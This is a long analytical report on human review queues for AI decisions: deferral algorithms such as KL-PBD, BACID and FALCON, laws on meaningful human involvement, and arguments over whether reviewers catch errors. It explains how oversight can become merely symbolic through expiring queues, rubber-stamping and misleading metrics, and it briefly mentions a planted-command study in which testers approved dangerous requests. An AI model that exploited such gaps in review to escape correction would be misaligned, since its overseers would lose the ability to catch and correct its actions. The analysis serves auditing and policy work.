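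Accuracy didn't always rise with confidence, so the best policy sometimes deferred questions at one confidence level and accepted the model's answers at a lower one. The questions to defer therefore don't always fall in a single band of scores, although Chow's rule and most moderation systems treat them as if they do.

The researchers also compared KL-PBD with rules that ignore the queue. Taking account of the queue brought no advantage if experts always finished a question before the next arrived, but KL-PBD and its variant generally did much better when experts were slower.

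However, a moving threshold can hide a shortage of staff. If the expert in the example worked at half the speed, the threshold with three questions waiting would fall from 44 to 9 percent. The system would answer far more questions by itself and the queue would stay short, much as U.S. Bank's cap on alerts kept its backlog down. An organisation that uses such a rule could measure the effect of the shortage by counting the questions that the system answered itself but would have deferred if the queue had been empty.

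### When the corrections stop

Selective feedback means the system learns the right answer only for items a person has reviewed. This can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the model is right 60 percent of the time at some confidence level, and the system defers items when it estimates the model's accuracy at that level to be below 69 percent. It estimates accuracy by averaging the reviews so far. If the first review finds the model right, the estimate is 100 percent. The system then stops deferring at that level, gets no more reviews to correct the estimate, and gives wrong answers 40 percent of the time from then on.

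Underestimating the model's accuracy is an error that corrects itself. If the model is wrong on the first reviewed item, its estimated accuracy is zero, so the system keeps deferring and further reviews bring the estimate closer to the truth. This wastes some of the reviewers' time, whereas an overestimate may never be corrected.

KL-PBD counters this by starting from an assumed accuracy of zero and then using the lowest accuracy that is statistically plausible given the reviews so far. For a run of 100,000 questions in which reviewers find the model right 90 percent of the time, its formula gives these estimates:

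| Completed reviews | Accuracy used by KL-PBD |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

With a threshold of 69 percent, the system would need slightly more than 100 reviews before it accepted the model's answers at that level. It would accept them sooner when the queue is longer and the threshold lower, so it gathers more evidence when the experts have time to spare. Saketos and colleagues also tested a version based on the plain average of past reviews, and it fell into the trap described above.

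They prove that, in the worst case, total regret (the extra loss from learning) grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. A hundred times as many questions would produce about ten times as much total regret, so regret per question would fall by about nine-tenths. Total regret grows much more slowly if the model's accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below the thresholds.

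In content moderation, a system may never get a review of some types of post. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95 percent of videos are harmful. The algorithm starts with no information about the videos and leaves them up. It estimates the usefulness of reviewing unfamiliar types optimistically, which is a standard remedy for lack of data. But text posts have longer lifetimes, so more of them join the queue. Reviewers always work on the type with the longer queue, so they may never reach the videos.

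In a simulation of this kind, about 38,000 videos arrived and nobody reviewed any of them. The algorithm's estimate of their average harm stayed at zero, so it left up roughly 36,000 harmful videos.

Their remedy, OLBACID, reserves one place at the front of the queue for a post whose type the system can't yet classify as harmful or harmless on average, so that it can learn from the review. Because only one such post can wait at a time, this learning takes little of the reviewers' time. In the simulation, OLBACID identified the videos as harmful early on.

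Both remedies depend on reviewers finishing the items that the system defers to them. If deferred items can expire unlabelled, several things change:

- The system learns more slowly. At a completion rate of 50 percent, it has to defer 200 items to get 100 labels.
- Deferral prevents fewer mistakes. If half of the deferred questions ended up with the model's answer anyway, a review would have to be twice as valuable to justify the same marginal cost. With three questions waiting in the earlier example, M(n) is more than half the cost of an error, so deferring wouldn't be worthwhile however inaccurate the model was.
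- The labels may be unrepresentative. Suppose half of the questions at some confidence level are easy and the model gets 80 percent of them right, while it gets only 40 percent of the hard ones right. If experts finish the easy questions and the hard ones expire, the estimate approaches 80 percent instead of the true 60.

Caution doesn't help with unrepresentative labels, because more reviews would only increase the system's confidence in a wrong estimate. Saketos and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the order of review doesn't depend on answers that nobody has checked yet. In a real queue it often would, since reviewers may put off difficult cases.

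OLBACID handles expiry better in one respect, because a post in the reserved place goes to a reviewer first. But if that post expired, the system would have to free the place for another post, or it would stop learning. An expired post also has to stay unlabelled. If the platform recorded it as "no violation found", the system would count a review that never happened as evidence that its model was right.

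### Tired reviewers and changing shifts

BACID and KL-PBD measure how busy reviewers are but not how well they work. Zhang and colleagues designed FALCON to account for fatigue. It decides whether to defer each item based on the item itself and how many items the reviewer has already handled in the session. A hard image may go to a person early in a session and to the model later, when the person has become less accurate. Each deferral also tires the reviewer slightly, so FALCON learns by trial and error which items to save the reviewer's attention for.

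A manager can set upper and lower limits on the share of items that people review. For instance, the researchers set the limits at 55 and 65 percent so that the model would decide about 40 percent of the items. During training, the system receives a growing penalty whenever the share falls outside the limits.

The simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse along an S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods by averaging each method's accuracy over all possible divisions of work between people and the model. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with each method trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test.

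| Reviewer's accuracy during the session | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Peaks after about 40 images, then falls gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images | 72.4 | 67.4 |

As expected, FALCON helped most when reviewers tired quickly. With a mixture of fatigue patterns, it beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3 points on four sets of images. It also did best when simulated reviewers of colon tissue images followed a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings.

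The simulation probably makes deferral look too good, because a simulated reviewer's chance of error depends only on fatigue, not on how confusing the image is. In the wildlife photograph experiment described earlier, people did much worse on the photographs that the model had misjudged. If FALCON's reviewers had the same weakness, sending them the model's hardest images would bring a smaller gain.

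FALCON also assumes that every item is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover until the next session. Mackworth's experiments suggest that a half-hour break can restore attention, but in FALCON's model only the number of items affects fatigue, so a break would make no difference. A hospital that followed the model would send a radiologist less work after lunch than they could handle.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a pool of experts that can change with every case. Each case arrives with a list of available experts, and the system can choose only from that list or decide the case itself. An expert's accuracy can also change over time, for example because of fatigue.

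The system learns only about the choice it makes, so if it asks one doctor, it doesn't find out whether another would have been right. To avoid settling too early on one option, it sometimes chooses at random. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical assumptions, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Under their general guarantee, halving the upper limit on average regret takes about eight times as many cases, compared with about four times as many under a more favourable condition.

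Their setting is easier than content moderation in one important way, because the system still finds out whether it was right when it decides a case itself. A platform that leaves a post up usually doesn't find out, so it would need remedies like those of KL-PBD and OLBACID as well. The list of available experts is also a crude measure of capacity, since an expert who has just started a shift and one with 50 cases waiting both count as available.

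### What the rules assume

| Method | Can reviewers be wrong? | Do deferred items wait? | Do unreviewed items expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCCaF | Yes | No | No |
| Long-run shares | Yes | No | No |
| BACID | No | Yes | In part |
| KL-PBD | No | Yes | No |
| FALCON | Yes | No | No |
| Varying experts | Yes | No | No |

None of the methods has a real queue and also allows for mistakes by reviewers. The methods with a queue assume that reviewers are always right, but a long queue can cause mistakes as well as delays, because reviewers may hurry to clear it.

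BACID can send far too many posts for review because it assumes that reviewers are perfect. In the example with guides and news clips, suppose each mistake costs 1 per period and the model is wrong on 40 percent of guides, so the expected loss is 0.4. If reviewers are wrong on 30 percent of them, a review reduces the expected loss by only 0.1. A guide's score should then be 1 instead of 4, so new guides should stop joining the queue when two are waiting instead of five. KL-PBD has the same weakness, and it would also learn from the experts' wrong answers as if they were correct.

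In KL-PBD, experts eventually answer every deferred question. In the main experiments, the queue has room for eight questions, and when it is full the model has to answer new ones itself. At the end of the run, the experts clear whatever is left. A late answer carries a higher penalty than a prompt one, but it is still useful no matter how late it comes.

BACID comes closest to modelling expiry, because a review has no value after people stop viewing the post. But the post stays in the queue and still takes up a reviewer's time. BACID partly avoids this waste by keeping its queues short, but it can't do so when reviewers are absent for long periods. Lykouris and Weng give an extreme example in which all the posts arrive while nobody is working and reach the end of their lifetimes before the first reviewer starts. No deferral rule can help in that case, although a different work schedule could.

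None of the papers behind the six methods in the table reports a test with working reviewers and a live queue. Wu and colleagues used some recorded answers from human annotators, which is more realistic than simulating answers but doesn't show how people would respond to a changing workload.

As an intermediate step, a company could replay its past review jobs under a new rule, as Facebook did with QUEST. It would also need people to check a random sample of expired items, since the records don't show what a reviewer would have decided.

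## Does the law require that a person actually looks?

Some laws require a person to look, but few set a firm limit on how long that person may take. A law can require that people are able to oversee a system, that a person makes the decision, or that a person makes it by a certain time. An organisation can meet the first requirement even if nobody reads its review queue, and the second even if the decision comes after the default outcome has caused harm.

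| Rule | Role of people | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | None for individual cases |
| EU data protection law, decisions with serious effects | A person must take part, unless an exception applies | Normally one month if someone requests a review |
| UK data protection law, decisions with serious effects | A person must usually be available on request | Normally one month from the request |
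| EU Digital Services Act, reports of illegal content | None, as software may decide | "Timely" |
| EU Digital Services Act, complaints about decisions | Qualified staff must supervise, and software may not decide alone | "Timely" |
| California, health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | A qualified professional must decide | Usually five business days before treatment, or 72 hours if urgent |

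### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

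Neither article generally requires anyone to read a particular case. The exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt. Where this rule applies, the legal default for an unreviewed match is that no one acts on it.

For other systems, a claimant could argue that oversight isn't effective if the queue is months long. The better basis for this argument is the customer's duty to give its overseers the necessary support, though that duty doesn't specify a number of staff or a waiting time. Article 14 is a weaker basis because it applies to the company that builds the system, which doesn't control how many reviewers its customers hire.

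Courts have had no chance to settle this because the rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

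### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

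Organisations often say that their software only advises and a person decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind her score and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

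The CJEU ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that treating only the bank as making a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

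The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what lenders did with it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court didn't say how often a person must depart from a score for the decision to count as theirs. Records of how long reviewers spent and what they read would be better evidence than a low overturn rate, which a very accurate model would also produce.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that they had played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

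The CJEU describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never objects. The European Commission has proposed rewording the article, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) says the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states appeared to have dropped the change from an early compromise text. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article therefore remains in force.

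### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

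Most organisations can therefore let software make significant decisions alone, provided they tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should consider the relevant information, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the result. The review has to happen in every case, before the organisation applies the decision. If a company spot-checks 500 of 10,000 automated refusals, the other 9,500 are still solely automated.

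By this standard, deferring an item to a queue does not count as human involvement if the item expires and the default takes effect. The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process doesn't include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An intelligence agency could argue that an unread queue provides that opportunity.

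The Act sets no deadline for a review that someone requests, although ministers can make regulations about how and when it must happen. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) applies the general limit for data protection requests. An organisation must act without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex or the person has made several. The police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable".

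The ICO's guidance was still forthcoming in November 2026, according to its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), so the final tests may differ from the draft. There is evidence that practice falls short of the draft. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). The ICO did not present this research finding as a ruling that any of the employers had broken the law.

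### Reports and complaints on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has separate rules for first reports and later complaints. When someone reports illegal content, Article 16 requires the platform to make a timely, diligent and objective decision and tell that person the result. The platform may use software to make the decision if it discloses this. Letting a report time out is harder to defend, because the platform has to decide something. But it could comply more easily by having a classifier decide to leave the post up than by hiring another moderator.

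Anyone who disagrees can then complain to the platform under Article 20, whether they reported the post or wrote it. The platform can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Closing a complaint automatically after a set time, as Meta did with the appeals in the Oversight Board's cases, seems to violate these requirements if the complaint falls under the DSA.

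The wording could allow minimal review. A platform might argue that staff supervise the decisions if they monitor an automated system and check a sample of its results. The words "not solely" suggest that a person must contribute to each decision, but the Act doesn't specify how much. It also doesn't define "timely" as a number of days.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal systems broke the DSA because users couldn't explain their side or provide supporting evidence. The finding concerns the information a reviewer would have and doesn't settle whether a person must read every complaint.

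### US rules and lawsuits

California has one of the clearest requirements that a person decide. Since January 2025, state law has barred health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also meet the deadlines in the table. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed batches of denials without opening the files. That practice would be hard to reconcile with this law.

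California privacy rules require many businesses to meet new obligations from January 2027 if they use technology to replace human decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, review it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. The rules on automated decisions don't apply to a business that meets this test, so businesses have a reason to add reviewers who qualify or to claim that they have them.

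Contracts can also create a duty to look. Families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used an algorithm in place of doctors to cut off payment for care after hospital stays. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed their contract claims to continue because the insurance documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2025 a federal court in California let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's process go ahead. Both rulings came at an early stage, so neither established what the reviewers had done.

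The penalties against U.S. Bank punished a shortage of review more directly, but they were imposed under anti-money-laundering law. That law gave customers no right to demand that an investigator look at their unreviewed transactions.

### A benefit payment stopped for six months

Suppose a model flags a benefit claim as possible fraud. The agency's software stops the claimant's monthly payment of 900 pounds or euros and puts the case in a six-month review queue. By the time anyone looks at the case, an innocent claimant will have gone without 5,400.

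Stopping the payments probably counts as a decision from the day it takes effect, although the agency might say that nobody has made a decision yet because the flag only starts an investigation. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court rejected a similar attempt to treat a score as mere preparation, and under the GDPR's introductory text a decision "may include a measure". The ICO gives the example of an automated freeze on a bank account, which can be a significant decision. The agency's best reply is that it will repay the money if the claimant is innocent, but the claimant could be evicted months before the repayment arrives.

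The agency is responsible for that decision, even if it bought the model from another company. If an outside company supplies the score as an independent business, as SCHUFA does, and the agency nearly always follows it, the company may have made an automated decision too.

In the EU, the claimant can first ask which law authorises the agency to stop payments automatically. The GDPR mentions fraud prevention as a possible purpose of such a law, but the law must include suitable safeguards. If there is no such law and no other exception applies, the agency should not have stopped the payment without a person's involvement. If there is such a law, the claimant can ask for an explanation, give their side, challenge the decision and have a person review it. Under the GDPR, the agency generally has one month to respond to requests, with a possible two-month extension, but the authorising law may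 set its own procedure.

In the UK, the claimant has similar rights, and a six-month wait for a requested review would exceed even the extended limit. If the stop was based partly on health data, as it might be for a disability benefit, the agency would generally also need a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

These time limits start when the claimant asks, so someone who doesn't know about the right may still wait six months. Requests also don't add reviewers, so reviewing some claims sooner delays others. Suppose the agency flags 1,000 claims a month, its reviewers decide 1,000 a month, and 6,000 are waiting. The average wait is six months whatever order the reviewers follow. If half of the claimants ask for a review and get one after a month, the other half will wait an average of 11 months.

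The agency could avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having an employee properly examine each case before payment stops. The claimant would then lose the right to a human review under those rules, but could still use the ordinary benefit appeals process. An employee who approves stopping hundreds of payments without opening the files would not meet the ICO's test.

When the AI Act's rules start to apply, the agency will also need trained overseers who can override the model, but it could have all of them in place and still have a six-month queue.

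US constitutional law gives some claimants stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. Payments therefore continue by default while recipients wait, and the government bears the cost if a claim is fraudulent. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), however, the court allowed the government to end disability benefits before a full hearing.

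### What platforms have to publish

The GDPR and the UK's 2025 Act don't require organisations to publish how many reviews they complete or how long people wait, so an outsider might never learn about the benefit agency's queue. The DSA requires more. Apart from the smallest companies, platforms must report at least once a year on:

- the number of notices about illegal content, how many they processed automatically, and the median time to act
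- the number of complaints, the decisions on them, how many decisions they reversed, and the median time to decide
- the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation

Very large platforms report twice a year and publish their moderator numbers by EU language, which is how TikTok's figure of six Estonian moderators became public. Platforms must also explain most restrictions to the affected user, including whether they used automation, and send these explanations to a public database. But when a report expires and the post stays up, the database has no entry for it, because the platform hasn't restricted anything.

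Expired complaints could also go unnoticed in the other figures. In the earlier example, reviewers decided only 2,500 of 10,000 appeals and the rest expired. Suppose the limit was 48 hours and the reviewers' median time was 20 hours. The published figures would depend on whether the platform counted an expired appeal as a decision.

| Figure | Expired appeals counted as decisions | Expired appeals left out |
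|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Decisions | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Decisions reversed | 750 | 750 |
| Median time | 48 hours | 20 hours |

Leaving out the expired appeals makes the platform look faster, but readers could notice that 7,500 complaints have no decision, even if some might still be pending. Counting the expired appeals as decisions hides this gap. The only clue would then be a median that equals the platform's time limit, which readers could recognise only if they knew the limit.

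## When does a defer option count as real oversight?

An organisation can follow most of these laws and still run a review queue that prevents very little harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by its results and call it effective if it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. For a defer option, this depends on four conditions:

- The system defers the cases it would otherwise get wrong.
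- A person reaches them while a decision can still make a difference.
- That person can judge the case and change the outcome.
- The default outcome is tolerable for the cases that nobody reaches.

### Hard cases for each condition

Meta's cross-check queue guaranteed human review of every flagged post from listed users, but the lists were a poor way to choose which posts to review. According to the Oversight Board, Meta picked the users largely for business reasons, and it was less clear how journalists and civil society groups could get listed. A pop star's obvious violation could therefore get several reviews while a reporter's wrongly flagged post got none.

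A system that chooses well which cases to defer also needs fewer human reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other needed 29.6 percent, presumably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

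Reaching a case immediately may not be enough if the reviewer needs time to understand it. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots were already in the cockpit, but they failed to recover from the stall that followed, and all 228 people on board died. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Those rules don't test whether a pilot with little practice at flying by hand can use that time well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a stricter standard: the time available must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. If it doesn't, the action shouldn't be in an approval queue.

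During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear plant's operators could intervene but lacked the information to do it well. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators thought too much water was flowing and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically and should have been left running. People may also not realise what they are missing. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular code.

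Other reviewers understand the case but can't change the result. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this a "pseudo-option" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. At Meta, only specialist teams could apply some exceptions to the rules, so an ordinary moderator who saw that a post deserved one couldn't grant it.

A bad default makes other weaknesses more dangerous. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. A safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until just before the crash. Elish notes that the Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber's self-driving mode turned them off. If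 the driver did nothing, the car kept going, so safety depended on one person's unbroken attention, which Mackworth's experiments suggest people can't keep up for long.

### The case against relying on reviewers

Elish and Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, give the main arguments for doubting that a human reviewer is a safeguard. Together, they make a case with four steps:

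1. Many rules permit risky automated systems on the assumption that people will catch the errors.
2. People usually can't do this reliably.
3. The promise of human review still makes a flawed system look safe enough to use.
4. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the nearest person instead of those who designed or chose it.

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some say officials must keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts all three approaches. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's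 output can make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

Part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks it is harder to judge a prediction than to make one.

Green's example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider its scores if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, a judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

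After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the arrest on "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but their superiors had chosen a tool that would constantly produce bad matches.

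Elish calls a person in the investigators' position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline attributed it mainly to human error, although it began with a recurring filter problem that managers had ignored. Within days of the Uber crash, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

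The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. Good records could protect reviewers in a similar way, for example by showing that a moderator who approved an item had 5,000 others waiting.

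Recent critics extend the argument to newer systems. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it can make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that a person can reasonably oversee a narrow tool by asking whether its output makes sense in context. But general-purpose AI does the analysis itself, so checking it properly takes up the time it was supposed to save. In the earlier cost formula, d rises until reviewing the work takes about as long as doing it.

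Green proposes "institutional oversight," in which an agency must first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and then get public approval. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers.

### What imperfect review can still do

Some of the best evidence that human reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm shows them a risk score for each report, but for a time some of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were more likely to override a score when it was badly miscalculated, apparently because they used what they had heard on the call or seen in other records. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When scores were too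 high, the pattern was clear only among the highest scores.

Green acknowledges this result but weighs it against a larger body of contrary evidence. But much of that evidence may not transfer well to real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial tasks and conceptual arguments, with little about how people oversee AI at work. The hotline staff were doing their real jobs and had information that the algorithm lacked. Green would answer that an organisation should have to prove that its own reviewers have such an advantage, because the people affected are the ones harmed if they don't.

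Deferral also avoids part of the problem with the reviewer's job, because people get the cases where the system is weakest instead of having to check a system that is usually better than they are. Sterz and colleagues describe a version in which a model produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. Deferral won't always work, since people can find the same cases difficult, as they did with the wildlife photographs the model had misjudged.

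Another defence is that reviewers can improve a system without seeing every case. They can estimate the system's error rate by checking a random sample, and someone else can then retrain it or turn it off. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from correcting individual outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that when a system takes many actions, setting fixed limits on what it may do and auditing a sample of its actions will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. Sampling would also supply the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce, so the two sides nearly agree on this point. But estimating how often a system stops benefit payments by mistake does not restore them to the people affected.

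Deferral can also stop an irreversible act. When silence counts as a refusal, this protection comes largely from the default rather than the reviewer. It disappears if the reviewer approves a dangerous request, as most testers did in Anthropic's planted-command study.

Sterz and colleagues partly answer Elish's objection about blame by defining an effective overseer as someone with enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. In their view, the first three make a person morally responsible for what happens, so someone who lacks any of them isn't an effective overseer and shouldn't take the blame. An organisation can apply this test before an accident by asking, for example, whether a moderator with twelve seconds per post could know enough. It can't make the press or the courts use the same test afterwards, and Gaube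 and colleagues accept that symbolic oversight can turn reviewers into scapegoats.

Green raises one objection that better review cannot answer. If a system should not be used at all, for instance because it violates people's rights even when it is accurate, better reviewers only make its use easier to defend.

### One thousand deferred actions

Suppose an AI agent defers 1,000 actions, 300 of them harmful. If every action went ahead by default, the default would be wrong 300 times. Now suppose people review a random 60 percent of the actions and catch 70 percent of the harmful ones they see.

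- They see 180 harmful actions and stop 126.
- They miss the other 54.
- Nobody looks at the remaining 120.

Review therefore corrects 126 errors and leaves 174. Both sides of the debate can cite this result, since reviewers prevent 42 percent of the harm but more than half still happens. Reviewers never saw about 69 percent of the remaining errors, so it would be unfair to blame them for those.

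The result also assumes that reviewers never block a harmless action. If they block 30 percent of the 420 harmless actions they see, they create 126 new errors, as many as they correct. These errors would be examples of the harmful overrides that concern Green.

If reviewers don't make that mistake, the verdict depends on the default and on how much worse a harmful action is than a wrongly blocked one. The table counts each wrongly blocked action as 1 and leaves out the reviewers' time.

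| Policy | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Total cost if a harmful action costs 1 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, allow everything | 300 | 0 | 300 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Review, allow what nobody reaches | 174 | 0 | 174 | 870 | 8,700 |
| Review, block what nobody reaches | 54 | 280 | 334 | 550 | 2,980 |
| No review, block everything | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

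When allowing a harmful action is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best policy is to review actions and allow any that nobody reaches. When allowing a harmful action is five times as bad, review is still worthwhile, but only if unreviewed actions stay blocked. If they go ahead, the weighted total of mistakes is 870, which is worse than blocking everything without review.

When a harmful action does 50 times as much damage as a harmless one does good, blocking everything is best, because the 54 harmful actions that reviewers approve outweigh the 420 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to catch more than 95 percent of the harmful actions they see before it made sense to let them approve any actions at all. An organisation that added reviewers to make such a system safe enough to use would be making the mistake that Green describes.

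### What an auditor should measure

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess oversight. An auditor could use a checklist, such as whether an organisation has trained its reviewers and given them a stop button, or run experiments that measure whether people catch errors. Experiments are more informative but expensive. They also warn that an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. The organisation should therefore choose its measures and targets in advance.

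*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like control, and recommends checking whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. This can't be determined from any single figure, because each useful one has a weakness.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | The share of deferred items that a person decided | It rises if staff click through items or the system defers fewer |
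| Age of the oldest items | Whether some items wait much longer than the average | It falls when old items expire, or when a transfer to another queue restarts the clock |
| Expiries by default outcome | How many unreviewed items the system accepted, rejected or left on hold | It is too low if the software records expired items as "decided" |
| Overturn rate | How often reviewers reverse the first decision | It rises if reviewers reverse good decisions, and falls if they miss bad ones |
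| Time per review | Whether reviewers had time to read the item | Staff can leave an item open without reading it |
| Results on seeded items | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Random sample of expired items | The error rate among items that nobody reviewed | The sample may be too small, or the check too hasty |

An overturn rate of zero is a warning sign if the system is known to make mistakes. But a high rate isn't necessarily good, because people may override correct decisions. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions, which could encourage staff to disagree at random.

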